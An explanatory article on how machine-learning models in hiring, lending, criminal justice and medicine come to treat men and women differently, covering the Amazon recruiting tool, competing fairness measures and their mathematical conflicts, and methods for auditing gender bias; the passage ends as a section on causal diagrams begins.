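# Can AI be trained to treat men and women equally? What people must decide and what debiasing can do

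## How does a model come to treat men and women differently?

Employers, banks, police forces and courts use computer models to help decide whom to interview, whom to lend to and whom to treat as dangerous. Such a model gives each person a score, which uses the records of earlier people to estimate how likely that person is to do well in a job, repay a loan or commit another offence. A recruiter, loan officer or judge may consider the score before deciding, or the score alone may determine the decision. To produce the scoring rules, engineers give a program thousands or millions of past cases, and the program searches for the combination of details that best matches how those cases ended. In machine learning, this search is called training.

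In many of these decisions gender is a protected attribute, meaning that the law or the system's designer forbids unjustified differences in treatment based on it. A model can still score men and women differently without anyone on the team intending it. In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, Barocas and Selbst (2015) told the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles job discrimination, that such discrimination almost always emerges from the process rather than from a programmer's conscious choice. They said this can make it unusually hard to trace, explain to a court or correct.

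An "inclusive" system works as well for groups poorly served by past records as it does for everyone else, and makes equally fair decisions about them. A diagnostic model that misses more disease in women than in men fails the first requirement, and a hiring model that marks down qualified women fails the second. People disagree about how to measure fairness because there are several competing measures of equality.

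The best-known example is a recruiting tool that Amazon built and then abandoned. Dastin (2018) described it for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, drawing on five people familiar with the work. From 2014 a team in Edinburgh, which grew to about a dozen people, wrote programs that rated job candidates from one to five stars. One of the five sources said the hope was to put in 100 CVs, get back the top five and hire those candidates. By 2015 the company had realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical posts were not gender-neutral, and by the start of 2017 it had disbanded the team. The technology was far simpler than the language models used to assess CVs today, so it is easier to see how the bias arose.

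### From past records to a decision

Building a model starts with choosing the label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. An employer wants good employees, but personnel files don't record who is good, so somebody has to pick a stand-in, such as whether the person was hired, got high ratings from a manager, or stayed for two years. Barocas and Selbst stressed that reasonable people will disagree about which stand-in to use, and that each choice may have a greater or lesser effect on women or any other protected group.

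The stand-in may also reflect old prejudice. If managers turned away women they should have hired, the records list those women as "not hired", and the model is trained as if they were unsuitable. Barocas and Selbst gave the example of an employer who had consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges; a computer trained on those decisions may go on rejecting them. Three years later, Dastin reported a similar case at Amazon, where the tool had downgraded graduates of two all-women's colleges. Labels that look like plain facts can also reflect prejudice. Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, give the example of length of service, which employers like to predict because turnover is expensive. Women are among the groups more likely to meet discrimination and harassment at work. If they leave sooner because of it, a model that rewards long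 service will score women lower.

Unequal treatment can also come from the features, the pieces of information about a person that the model takes as input, such as years of experience, degrees and the words on a CV. A model can pick up gender even when it is not one of the features, because others can act as proxies, which carry information about gender without naming it. Examples are a gap in employment, since women do more of the caring that interrupts careers, and the pitch of a voice in a video interview.

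Classifiers can guess an applicant's gender from a CV better than chance, even after the obvious clues are removed. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, tested this on 709,000 CVs sent to eight American IT firms. They paired each man's CV with that of a woman who had the same degree and field, similar skills and nearly the same experience, because men and women tend to have different jobs, which would make guessing easy. Then they deleted names, addresses, hobbies and words such as "waitress" and "salesman", and trained classifiers to guess gender from the rest. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, a simple model that looked only at which words occurred scored 0.75. A language model, which can also pick up style and context, scored 0.82.

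In the third step, fitting, the program adjusts the weight on each feature until its predictions match the past cases as closely as possible. In an invented example, the firm hired 30 of every 100 men in the records and 15 of every 100 women. These are the base rates, the share of each group that has the outcome the model predicts. The model's inputs leave out gender but include the word "women's", which appears almost only on women's CVs. Applicants with that word were hired about half as often as men. Unless other features already account for the gap, a negative weight on the word brings the predictions closer to the records, so the program assigns it one.

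A model can also treat women worse because its training data contains too few of them. Training minimises the error over all cases together, so if nine in ten cases are men, a rule that suits men and misjudges women still looks accurate. Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, trained models to recognise 14 chest diseases on X-rays. They held the number of images constant, gave the male and female sets equal numbers of cases of each disease, and varied only the proportion of women. Models trained on only one gender did worse on the other. Even with a 25 to 75 split, average performance on the smaller group was significantly lower than that of a balanced model. The balanced models did about as well on each gender as models trained on that gender alone.

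Collecting more data on women only sometimes reduces a model's bias against them. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) explains why with the example of two imagined colleagues. One has a smile detector that misses too many smiling women, and it improves when she adds more photographs of women. Her co-worker has a model that rates too few women as suitable for a job. Adding more women's files doesn't change this, because the labels in both the old and the new files are ratings by people who underrate women.

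The Amazon case could be either, or both. Dastin attributes it to the models learning from CVs submitted over ten years, most of them from men. Parasurama and Sedoc attribute it to the hiring history, in which men were more likely to be hired. Dastin does not say which outcome the models were trained to predict, so the published account cannot settle the question. But a male majority in the data would lead a model to penalise the word "women's" only if the word was associated with worse outcomes in the records, or if the model favoured CVs similar to the typical past applicant's.

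The last step is to choose a cut-off that turns the model's score into a yes-or-no decision, such as detaining anyone who scores seven or more out of ten or interviewing the top five candidates. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that any two groups will generally differ in their average risk and in how widely risk varies, so the same cut-off falls at a different point in each group's distribution. Worse, the same score may correspond to different risks for men and women. For example, a designer might choose seven because, in data mostly about men, half of the past offenders with that score offended again. If only a third of the women with a seven did so, the cut-off would subject women to strict treatment at a lower risk than men.

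There is some evidence that this happens. The Gender Equity Policy Institute's *How AI Fails Women* (2026) describes validation studies of two criminal-justice tools in which women were rearrested less often than men with the same score. The findings conflict for COMPAS, a risk score that American judges and parole officers use. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) cites one study in which a given score meant the same risk for both genders, and another which found that the tool systematically puts too many women in the high-risk groups. To check its own tool, a court would have to compare the scores with what the men and women who received them went on to do.

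The decisions then become records used to train later models. Applicants who score below the cutoff never get the chance to show that the score was wrong, while those above it supply the next round of examples. Fabris and colleagues describe such a loop in hiring, where a dismissal shortens an employee's recorded length of service, and that record then informs the models that choose later applicants.

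### What Amazon's engineers edited

Amazon's team built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and trained them to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' CVs. The models gave little weight to skills that most IT applicants shared, such as writing various kinds of computer code, because a detail that everyone has does not help to tell people apart. They relied partly on style instead, favouring candidates who used verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". They also penalised the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and the two colleges.

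The engineers edited the programs to ignore these terms. Dastin's sources said this could not guarantee that the models wouldn't find other discriminatory ways to sort candidates, and the work of Parasurama and Sedoc shows why. One of the words that most helped their language model to recognise a woman was "Wellesley", the name of a women's college, which any careful reader would remove. But "diligently" and "collaboratively" also ranked high for women, as did "personally" and "technically" for men, and nobody reading through 50,000 terms would pick those out. An engineer can neutralise every word that looks suspicious and still leave hundreds that together give much the same information about a candidate's gender.

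The case is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Besides its gender bias, the tool often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, its results were almost random, and executives lost hope for the project. Dastin doesn't say how much the word "women's" lowered a candidate's star rating. Amazon told him that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", though it did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

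Amazon kept pursuing the idea. ERE's *Why Is Amazon Encouraging Recruiters to Resign?* (2022) described a leaked memo about a later system, "Automated Applicant Evaluation". In an undated statement, Amazon says it now uses machine learning for certain roles to move some applicants forward without waiting for a recruiter to read their CVs. It says recruiters review everyone else and that it monitors the results across gender, but it publishes no numbers with the statement.

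### Unequal outcomes and discrimination

If a model selects fewer women than men, whether it has discriminated depends on the reason for the difference and whether that reason is good enough. In law, direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of their gender, while indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that disadvantages one gender without sufficient justification.

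In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Others reported similar gaps, and the New York State Department of Financial Services investigated Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the card. Its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) covers nearly 400,000 applications from New Yorkers. The department looked for both kinds of discrimination and found evidence of neither. Men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results. Spouses who shared their money often had different credit histories, for example because only one of them was named on the mortgage.

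In a contrasting case reported by the Gender Equity Policy Institute, a large American online lender's pricing model rated women as riskier than their actual repayments justified, so they paid too much for their loans.

A model may treat equal credit histories equally even when the histories themselves have an unequal past. The New York regulator added that women in the United States still generally qualify for less credit, and at higher cost, than white men, and that before the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of the 1970s a woman typically needed a man to co-sign her loan. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) uses the term "historical bias" for cases where a relevant variable depends on a characteristic such as gender although in principle it should not. A dataset cannot show whether the variable should depend on gender. Sometimes it should. The textbook chapter *Fairness* notes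 that a patient's sex may be highly relevant to a diagnosis, while American law forbids a lender to use it in deciding on a mortgage.

### Two genders in the records

Nearly all of this evidence compares two groups, because most datasets record only two. *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) describes how the widely used COMPAS data code gender as male or female, and the hospital X-ray collections do the same. Larrazabal and colleagues remark that "sex" might be the more accurate word for the label in their data, since an X-ray shows anatomy. Datasets often use a single column to represent both anatomy and social identity.

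When people haven't been asked their gender, analysts guess it. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruiting on the job site Jobindex, used about 600,000 pairs of first names and self-reported genders to label each job seeker who had not reported a gender as Male or Female, whichever was more common for the name. It left people with blank or unfamiliar names unlabelled. This method works well enough for comparing large groups, but it cannot identify anyone as non-binary, and it will mislabel a woman whose name usually belongs to men, or a transgender person who still appears under an old name. Fabris and colleagues note that research on promotion has mostly treated gender as binary too, although recent studies find that non-binary workers also face barriers to promotion. An audit based on such records can show equal results for men and women without testing how the system treats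 anyone else.

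## What can "equal treatment" mean, and why must people choose?

Anyone who wants a model to treat men and women equally has to decide what should be equal, as *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) points out. In hiring, it could be the share of each gender that gets the job, the chance that a capable person gets it, or the reliability of the model's recommendations. Researchers have proposed formulas for all of these. When the share of capable candidates differs between men and women, a model that satisfies one formula usually violates another, so people have to choose which one to satisfy.

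A hypothetical employer has 200 applicants. Of the 100 men, 60 would succeed in the job, and of the 100 women, 40 would. The employer's model selects 75% of the people of either gender who would succeed (its true positive rate, or TPR) and 25% of those who would fail (its false positive rate, or FPR). It therefore selects 55 men, of whom 45 succeed, and 45 women, of whom 30 succeed.

### Six measures of equality

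Demographic parity means equal selection rates:

P(selected | man) = P(selected | woman)

Here P stands for probability and the bar means "given that". The model fails because it selects 55% of the men and 45% of the women. An auditor needs only the decisions and the applicants' genders to check this and doesn't have to wait to see who succeeds.

Conditional demographic parity requires equal selection rates only among people who are alike in some chosen respect C, such as the kind of post they applied for:

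P(selected | man, C = c) = P(selected | woman, C = c), for every value c

Suppose that 75 of the men but only 25 of the women applied for technical posts, and everyone else applied for office posts. If the model selected 60% of the technical applicants and 40% of the office applicants, whatever their gender, it would still select 55 men and 45 women in total. It would nevertheless satisfy conditional demographic parity. People would still have to decide whether it is fair to hold the type of post constant. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) recommends that organisations report the remaining gap, which it calls conditional demographic disparity, as a first step towards accountability under European law.

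Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed comparing a model's errors instead. Their "equal opportunity" means that people who would succeed have the same chance of selection, whatever their gender:

P(selected | man, would succeed) = P(selected | woman, would succeed)

Equalised odds adds the same condition for people who would fail:

P(selected | man, would fail) = P(selected | woman, would fail)

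The employer's model passes both tests. But to run them on real decisions, the employer would have to know how the rejected applicants would have performed. *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2021) notes that a bank is very unlikely to lend to people who fail its risk assessment just to find out whether they would repay.

Predictive parity concerns the people the model selects:

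P(would succeed | selected man) = P(would succeed | selected woman)

The share of selected people who succeed is the model's precision. It is 82% for men and 67% for women, so the model fails predictive parity. A manager who knew this would have a reason to trust the model more when it recommends a man than when it recommends a woman. For models that give scores, the related condition is calibration, which means that men and women with the same score succeed at the same rate. A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity once someone sets a cut-off, because the scores above the cut-off may be spread differently for men and women.

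Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, compare each applicant with an imagined version of the same person. A model is counterfactually fair to a woman if its prediction would have been the same had she been a man:

P(Ŷ[G←woman](U) = y | X = x, G = woman) = P(Ŷ[G←man](U) = y | X = x, G = woman), for every prediction y

Ŷ is the model's prediction, G is gender, X is the information in her file, and U stands for background factors that gender does not influence. The arrow means that the analyst sets gender to the given value. Suppose the woman's CV has a three-year gap. The analyst estimates her background factors from the file, changes her gender to "man", works out how the file would then have looked, perhaps without the gap, and runs the model again. If the score goes up, the model is not counterfactually fair. Changing only "Ms" to "Mr" would miss any effect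 that gender has on the score through the gap.

An analyst cannot tell from the head count of 200 applicants whether the employer's model passes this test. The analyst also needs a causal model, which is a set of equations for what gender influences and by how much. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that these equations are a strong assumption. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes an "Unfairness Score", the fraction of people whose prediction would change, but analysts cannot apply it directly when records of gender are incomplete.

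Researchers disagree about how much counterfactual fairness adds to demographic parity. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, proves that a counterfactually fair algorithm also satisfies demographic parity, and that a trivial change makes any algorithm with demographic parity counterfactually fair. Intuitively, if predictions use only factors that gender does not influence, and these factors are distributed alike among men and women, both groups will have the same selection rate. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects the equivalence and defends looking at how group membership affects each individual. Even so, an employer who adopts counterfactual fairness should expect roughly equal selection rates, and therefore the same conflict that demographic parity has with unequal base rates.

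### Why the measures conflict

The conflict follows from counting. In a group where a share p would succeed, the model makes TPR·p correct selections per applicant. A share 1 − p would fail, so it also makes FPR·(1 − p) mistaken selections. Precision is the correct selections divided by all selections:

precision = TPR·p / (TPR·p + FPR·(1 − p))

For the men this is 0.45 / 0.55, or 82%, and for the women 0.30 / 0.45, or 67%. It is easier to see why the two differ if one divides the correct selections by the mistaken ones:

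correct / mistaken = (TPR / FPR) × (p / (1 − p))

Under equalised odds, the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate (TPR / FPR) is the same for both genders, here 3. Multiplying this by p / (1 − p), where p is the base rate, gives the number of correct selections for every mistaken one. Since p / (1 − p) is 1.5 for men and 0.67 for women, the model makes 4.5 correct selections for every mistaken one among men and 2 among women. As long as the base rates differ and the model makes some mistaken selections, it cannot have both equal error rates and equal precision.

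To explain a dispute over race, Chouldechova (2017) derived this result from an equivalent equation in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. Journalists at ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating from COMPAS. The company behind the tool replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova analysed the records of 6,150 defendants and found that both sides were right. In those records, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants had reoffended, and because those rates differed, a tool that satisfied the company's measure had to fail ProPublica's.

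Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar theorem for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups for people who have the predicted outcome, and equal average scores across groups for people who do not. A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. Even meeting them approximately requires data that come close to one of these exceptions. The theorem also applies when a person assigns the scores, so replacing the model with a recruiter would not avoid the conflict.

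Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions, but they don't guarantee it. Giving everyone the same score would then meet all three, but the score would be useless. For yes-or-no decisions, *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) adds another exception, a model that never wrongly selects anyone. If the employer's model picked 30 of the 60 capable men, 20 of the 40 capable women and nobody else, it would have equal error rates and 100% precision for both groups, but it would miss half of the capable candidates.

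Demographic parity clashes with equalised odds for a related reason. A group's selection rate is FPR + p·(TPR − FPR), where p is its base rate. If men and women have the same error rates, their selection rates differ by the difference in base rates multiplied by TPR − FPR. In the example, that is 0.2 × 0.5, or ten percentage points. Closing this gap while keeping equalised odds would require TPR to equal FPR, which would make the model no better than a lottery. A perfect model would widen the gap to twenty points, because it would select 60 men and 40 women.

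The table compares several ways of selecting from the same 200 people. Each cell gives the figure for men and then for women.

| Way of selecting | Number selected | Share of capable people selected | Share of others selected | Share of those selected who succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The employer's model | 55, 45 | 75%, 75% | 25%, 25% | 82%, 67% |
| The same model, adjusted to 50 of each | 50, 50 | 68%, 77% | 23%, 32% | 82%, 62% |
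| Equal opportunity and predictive parity | 60, 40 | 75%, 75% | 38%, 17% | 75%, 75% |
| Demographic parity and predictive parity | 40, 40 | 50%, 75% | 25%, 17% | 75%, 75% |
| A perfect model | 60, 40 | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% |

The adjusted model replaces five recommended men, chosen at random, with five women chosen at random from those it had rejected. The employer then gets about 72 successful employees instead of 75, a modest loss, but the gap in precision widens. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) discusses combining equal opportunity with predictive parity and warns that people should look at the drawbacks before they aim for it. Under this combination, a man who would fail is more than twice as likely to get the job as a woman who would fail. The two rows with 75% precision also assume a new model that is better than the employer's at recognising which women would fail.

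### Treating like cases alike, or correcting for disadvantage

Formal equality means applying the same rule to everyone. Substantive equality means also taking account of people's existing disadvantages, so that they have an equal chance in practice. An employer who cared only about formal equality would rank all 200 applicants by how likely they are to succeed and accept that most of the best-ranked are men. One who cared about substantive equality would also want to know why only 40 of the women would succeed. If managers in this firm give men more training and support, the women's lower base rate is itself a result of unequal treatment.

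The principle of formal equality, "treat like cases alike", does not by itself determine which measure of fairness to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* observes that this principle can support both sides of the COMPAS dispute. It favours equalised odds if people count as alike when they would behave the same way, and predictive parity if they count as alike when they have the same score.

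The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that of eleven proposed statistical criteria, none except perhaps calibration is necessary for a prediction to be fair. In a simplified version of his example, everyone in two rooms holds a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads. In Room A, half the coins have a 90% chance and half have a 10% chance. In Room B, half have a 60% chance and half have a 40% chance. The base rate of heads is 50% in both rooms, and the best possible rule is to predict heads for every coin marked above 50%. This rule correctly predicts 90% of the heads in Room A but only 60% in Room B, and its predictions of heads are right at those same rates. Nobody has wronged the people in Room B, whose coins are harder to predict. Hedden accepts that unequal error rates may be a sign of unfairness, and he limits his claim to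 predictions, since people can still use a fair prediction unfairly.

The argument is convincing for coins, because their markings are correct and nobody could have better information. But personnel records may be wrong, as when a manager underrates women, and predictions may be less accurate for women only because the firm has employed so few of them. The encyclopedia cites Lazar and Stone, who consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its designers could improve it without unreasonably harming predictions for others. It also cites Hu's objection that a score calibrated for men and women will not be calibrated for every other group those people belong to, so it cannot mean the same thing for every group.

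Foulds and Pan argue the other side in *Are Parity-Based Notions of AI Fairness Desirable?*, where they separate predicting from deciding. Estimating who will repay a loan is a statistical task, but granting the loan distributes a resource, and a society may have reasons to distribute it more equally than the predictions would suggest. They repeat an analogy from a 1965 speech by President Lyndon Johnson about Black Americans, in which two people run a race, one of them in shackles. Halfway through, the judges remove the shackles, but that runner is still forty yards behind even though the rules are now the same for both.

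Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity rules out even a perfect model when base rates differ, and that it permits careless treatment of one group. The employer could choose 50 men carefully and draw 50 women by lottery, and only 20 of those women would succeed. The selection rates would be equal, but the results would seem to confirm the managers' prejudice. Wachter and colleagues, who favour substantive equality, concede that if a bank enforces equal lending rates blindly, it may lend to people who cannot repay because discrimination has lowered their wages, and some of them will go bankrupt.

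These objections matter most when a mistaken approval hurts the person who receives it, as a loan they can't repay does. They have less force for interviews, where an applicant who does badly loses only a few hours. An employer can also easily prevent the lottery by ranking the women as carefully as the men. Foulds and Pan conclude that equal selection rates are a reasonable goal in some contexts, while critics usually attack a stronger claim.

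Kusner and colleagues try to avoid the conflict between equal opportunity and predictive parity by changing the outcome being predicted. If prejudiced employers keep some people out of work, those people will default on loans more often, so under this approach lenders would not base decisions on default itself. They would predict a version of the outcome built only from factors that the protected attribute does not influence. Its base rates are equal by construction, so the two standards no longer clash. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) similarly transforms the data into an imagined world without the unjust differences. The mathematics works, but applicants have to repay their loans in the real world, where those differences remain. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity* considers the same problem for students who are admitted to college but are still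 less likely to graduate. It argues that people should not be fatalistic about such outcomes, and that the scores can help decide who goes on to a further stage of selection. That is a good answer only if the college will support those students.

*Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), a report for the Manhattan Institute think tank, presents the choice as one between fairness to individuals and fairness to groups. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) argues that this framing is misguided, and that people actually disagree about how far structural discrimination has shaped the data. Someone who thinks women have to be better than men to get the same rating can defend an adjustment as fair to each individual woman, while someone who accepts the ratings as accurate will see it as a favour to a group.

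*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016) describes two opposing assumptions. One, "what you see is what you get", is that the data reflect people's real qualities. The other, "we're all equal", is that the groups do not differ in the quality that matters, so any gap in the data is a distortion. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) notes that the real quality is typically unmeasurable, so people have to assume one or the other. Hardt and colleagues proved a related limit on their own method. Situations that call for different judgements about fairness can produce identical statistics, and no test based only on predictions, outcomes and gender can tell them apart.

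There is also a position between these assumptions: forty may really be the number of women who would succeed, but the reason for that number may be unjust. Better labels are the obvious remedy for wrong records, and they are hard to argue against. But if the records are right and the cause is unjust, any correction will burden someone, and people have to decide whether that should be the employer, the rejected men or the taxpayer.

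### Measures that preserve bias and measures that transform it

Wachter and colleagues sort the measures by how they handle inequality already in the data. They imagine a perfect classifier, one that reproduces every label in the records. If such a classifier would always satisfy a measure, the measure is "bias preserving", because a system can satisfy it while repeating whatever pattern the labels contain. If not, the measure is "bias transforming", and people have to decide explicitly which differences the system may show.

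Equal opportunity, equalised odds, predictive parity and calibration are bias preserving. The perfect model in the table satisfies all four while selecting 60 men and 40 women. Demographic parity, conditional demographic parity and counterfactual fairness are bias transforming. Wachter and colleagues count 13 of 20 measures from a 2018 review as bias preserving.

Now suppose that 50 of the women in the example would do the job well, but prejudiced managers recorded ten of them as failures. The model selects 30 of the 40 women recorded as successes. It treats the other ten like everyone else with a bad record and selects two or three of them. A capable woman's chance of being selected is therefore about 65%, against 75% for a capable man. An audit that relies on the managers' records will still report equal opportunity. Comparing selection rates doesn't depend on those records, so it will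 still show the gap of 55 to 45, but not what caused it.

Wachter and colleagues recommend bias-transforming measures for decisions about people because they read European law as aiming at substantive equality. They admit that their case assumes existing inequality is a problem, and that someone who disagrees has no reason to object to preserving it. The name "bias preserving" can mislead, because Wachter and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic difference in how often groups receive positive decisions. For example, if a hospital's records correctly show that a disease is more common in men, a diagnostic model should preserve that difference.

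Bias-transforming measures can fail as well. Whoever chooses what to hold constant in conditional demographic parity can pick factors that make the gap disappear, although Wachter and colleagues point out that publishing the choice would at least let others challenge it. Even perfect demographic parity leaves the original cause in place. If the employer's managers train only the men, hiring 50 women and 50 men this year doesn't change that.

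Green (2021) argues in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that fairness seems impossible because people analyse one decision in isolation. He wants reformers to consider the inequality behind the decision and how much depends on it. The textbook chapter *Fairness* makes a similar point about mortgages. If a society paid reparations for past injustices, the groups might have similar wealth when they applied, and if housing were a basic right, banks might not need to make the decision at all. The employer in the example could train its managers or offer more places. This doesn't refute the theorems, and the employer still has to choose a measure to sort its current applications. But it can also try to change the base rates, which the theorems take as fixed.

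### What the mathematics leaves open

People must choose which measure of equal treatment to use, and those affected by a decision often want different ones. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* suggests that predictive parity matters more to the decision-maker, who wants to know how far to trust a recommendation, while error rates matter more to applicants. A woman who knows that the firm overlooks capable women may not apply, or may not acquire the skills. *Fairness* treats the choice as a requirement that the affected parties have to negotiate, like the system's other requirements.

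People must also decide which groups to compare. *Relative notions of fairness* gives a reason for paying particular attention to gender and race, which have limited people's access to jobs, education, credit and housing all at once, whereas one employer's odd preference affects only that employer's applicants. But equality between men and women can hide large differences among women. If 50 of the 100 women have children, the 45 selected might include 35 women without children and 10 mothers. Adding more groups reveals more of these gaps, but leaves fewer people in each comparison and creates more chances for the measures to conflict.

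The two kinds of error rarely do equal harm. In hiring, a wrongful rejection harms the applicant and a bad hire harms the employer. In criminal justice, where a "positive" is a high-risk rating, a false positive harms the defendant. Chouldechova cites estimates that failing to flag someone who reoffends is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as harmful as wrongly flagging someone who doesn't, which could justify very different cut-offs. The philosophers Babic and Johnson King, whom the encyclopedia cites, treat the ratio between the two errors as a sign of whether a decision-maker cares equally about each group. The employer's model wrongly selects 10 men and overlooks 15 capable ones, while it wrongly selects 15 women and overlooks 10 capable ones. By that measure it errs in women's favour, even though it satisfies equalised odds and selects fewer women than men.

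Finally, no real system achieves exact equality, so people must decide how large a gap to tolerate. A common American guideline treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The employer's model just passes, because 45 is 82% of 55, but the perfect model would fail, because 40 is only 67% of 60. Sample size matters too. With 100 men and 100 women, a gap of ten points or more would arise by chance about one time in six if the model selected both genders at the same underlying rate. With 10,000 of each, chance would not explain such a gap, and the employer would have to decide whether to defend it or change the model.

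## Can analysts find the factors that disadvantage women or men?

Analysts can usually find which features lower the scores of women or men, and often by how much. They cannot tell from the data alone whether the model should use those features. Four of the five tests they commonly run measure properties of the model or its data. The fifth, drawing a causal diagram, requires them to judge which reasons for a gap are acceptable.

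### Comparing results and guessing gender

The simplest test compares selection rates and error rates for men and women. It shows whether there is a gap, but not what causes it. If an employer selects 55 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the cause may be a biased model, a real difference in experience, or an advert that few qualified women saw.

A single overall figure can also hide gaps. According to Fabris and colleagues, most field experiments find discrimination against women in jobs that men dominate, and against men in jobs that women dominate. An agency that recruits both engineers and nurses might therefore select men and women at the same overall rate while disadvantaging women in engineering and men in nursing. Analysts should compare men and women separately for each job and each stage of hiring. If a CV screen rejects all but the strongest women, the women who reach the interview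 will be better on average than the men, so equal success rates at the interview may be a sign of bias.

Another test is to train a classifier to guess gender from the features the model receives. If it does better than chance, the features contain proxies for gender. Parasurama and Sedoc found such proxies in CVs. In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) looked for them in 8,992 letters supporting applicants to an American training programme for anaesthetists, 69% of which were about men. They replaced names with neutral markers and changed words such as "he", "Mr" and "father" to their female equivalents. DistilBERT, a small language model, guessed the applicant's gender almost perfectly from letters that kept their pronouns, and with 63% accuracy after the change.

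That 63% accuracy doesn't by itself show that the letters still signalled gender, because labelling every letter "male" would be right 69% of the time. But DistilBERT labelled 40% of the women's letters as female and only 26% of the men's, so a weak signal remained. Words that contributed to it included "humanitarian", "delightful" and "children" for women, and "military", "combat" and "humble" for men.

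Alexander and colleagues then masked the ten most telling nouns, verbs and adjectives for each gender and retrained the models. DistilBERT's success rate, averaged over the two genders, fell only from 57% to 56%, where guessing would score 50%. Llama 2, a larger model, did no better than labelling every letter male. An analyst who had tried only Llama 2 might have concluded that masking had removed the cues.

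A successful guess shows that the information is there, but not that a hiring model uses it. Alexander and colleagues had no records of who won a place, so they could not link the wording to any decision. Some of the words that make the guess possible also describe real experience, such as treating soldiers in combat, that a hospital might well want to know about.

### Changing the gender cue

An analyst can test whether a model responds to gender by changing "Ms" to "Mr" on an application, leaving everything else the same and running the model again. If the score changes, the title caused the change. The analyst needs only permission to submit applications to the model, not knowledge of which applicants later succeeded or how the model works inside.

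Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, turned this test into a method designed to audit individual decisions by applicant tracking systems, the software employers use to sort and rank applications. Barach had no access to a commercial system, so the study used a simple model trained on Adult, a public set of American census records, and treated an income above $50,000 as advancing to the next round. The model received each person's sex, race, education, weekly hours, type of employment and whether they were over 40. It advanced women at 8% of the rate for men. The audit then set sex, race and age to a common baseline, kept everything else fixed and compared each person's scores before and after the change.

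The test changed 8% of 14,653 decisions, including about 130 rejections that became acceptances. A reviewer who checked the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts would find 55% of those 130 people, compared with 6% for a reviewer who checked 5% by picking people from disadvantaged groups. These figures overstate how well the method works, because Barach counts a rejection as biased only if this same test reverses it. They also combine sex, race and age, so they don't measure how many women were rejected because of their sex.

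After Barach corrected every decision the audit had flagged, women still received favorable decisions at only 45% of the men's rate. Barach attributes the remaining gap to features such as education and weekly hours, which Barach classed as merit and therefore held fixed in the audit.

*Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023) proposes changing those other features as well. If a woman complains about a rejection, the analyst compares her with men whose files resemble the one she would have had as a man, perhaps with longer working hours, instead of men whose files match her actual one. Like counterfactual fairness, this requires a causal model.

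### Measuring each feature's contribution

An analyst who can see a model's weights can split its scores into parts. For a model that simply adds up weighted features, each feature's share of the gap between men's and women's average scores is:

weight × (men's average − women's average)

Suppose a hiring model subtracts four points for each year out of work, and male applicants have spent an average of half a year out of work and female applicants two years. Career gaps then account for −4 × (0.5 − 2), or six points, of the men's lead. For more complicated models, analysts often use a method called SHAP. They estimate how much the prediction changes when they add a feature to each possible combination of the others, then take a weighted average of those changes. Alexander and colleagues used SHAP to find many of the telling words in their letters.

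These breakdowns can mislead. If the hiring model also receives "years of continuous employment", training may split the penalty for time away from work between the two features, making each look minor. The breakdown may also be incomplete. One woman in Barach's data scored 28 points and was rejected, but scored 66 after the audit changed her sex, age and race. The accompanying explanation attributes about ten points to her sex, seven to her age and five to her race, which leaves 16 of the 38 added points unexplained. Barach calculated these amounts from a simplified copy of the model.

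A large contribution from a feature doesn't always change the decision. An applicant far below the cut-off would be rejected with or without it, while even a small contribution can lead to rejection for someone close to the cut-off. An earlier version of Barach's method ranked decisions by protected features' share of the total contributions. That ranking did worse than chance at finding the decisions those features had changed.

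### What the Berkeley figures cannot settle

A list of contributions doesn't show why women have longer career gaps, or whether an employer should take those gaps into account. Drawing a causal diagram at least makes analysts write down their assumptions. They draw an arrow from each cause to its effect, trace every path from gender to the decision, and mark the paths they consider acceptable.

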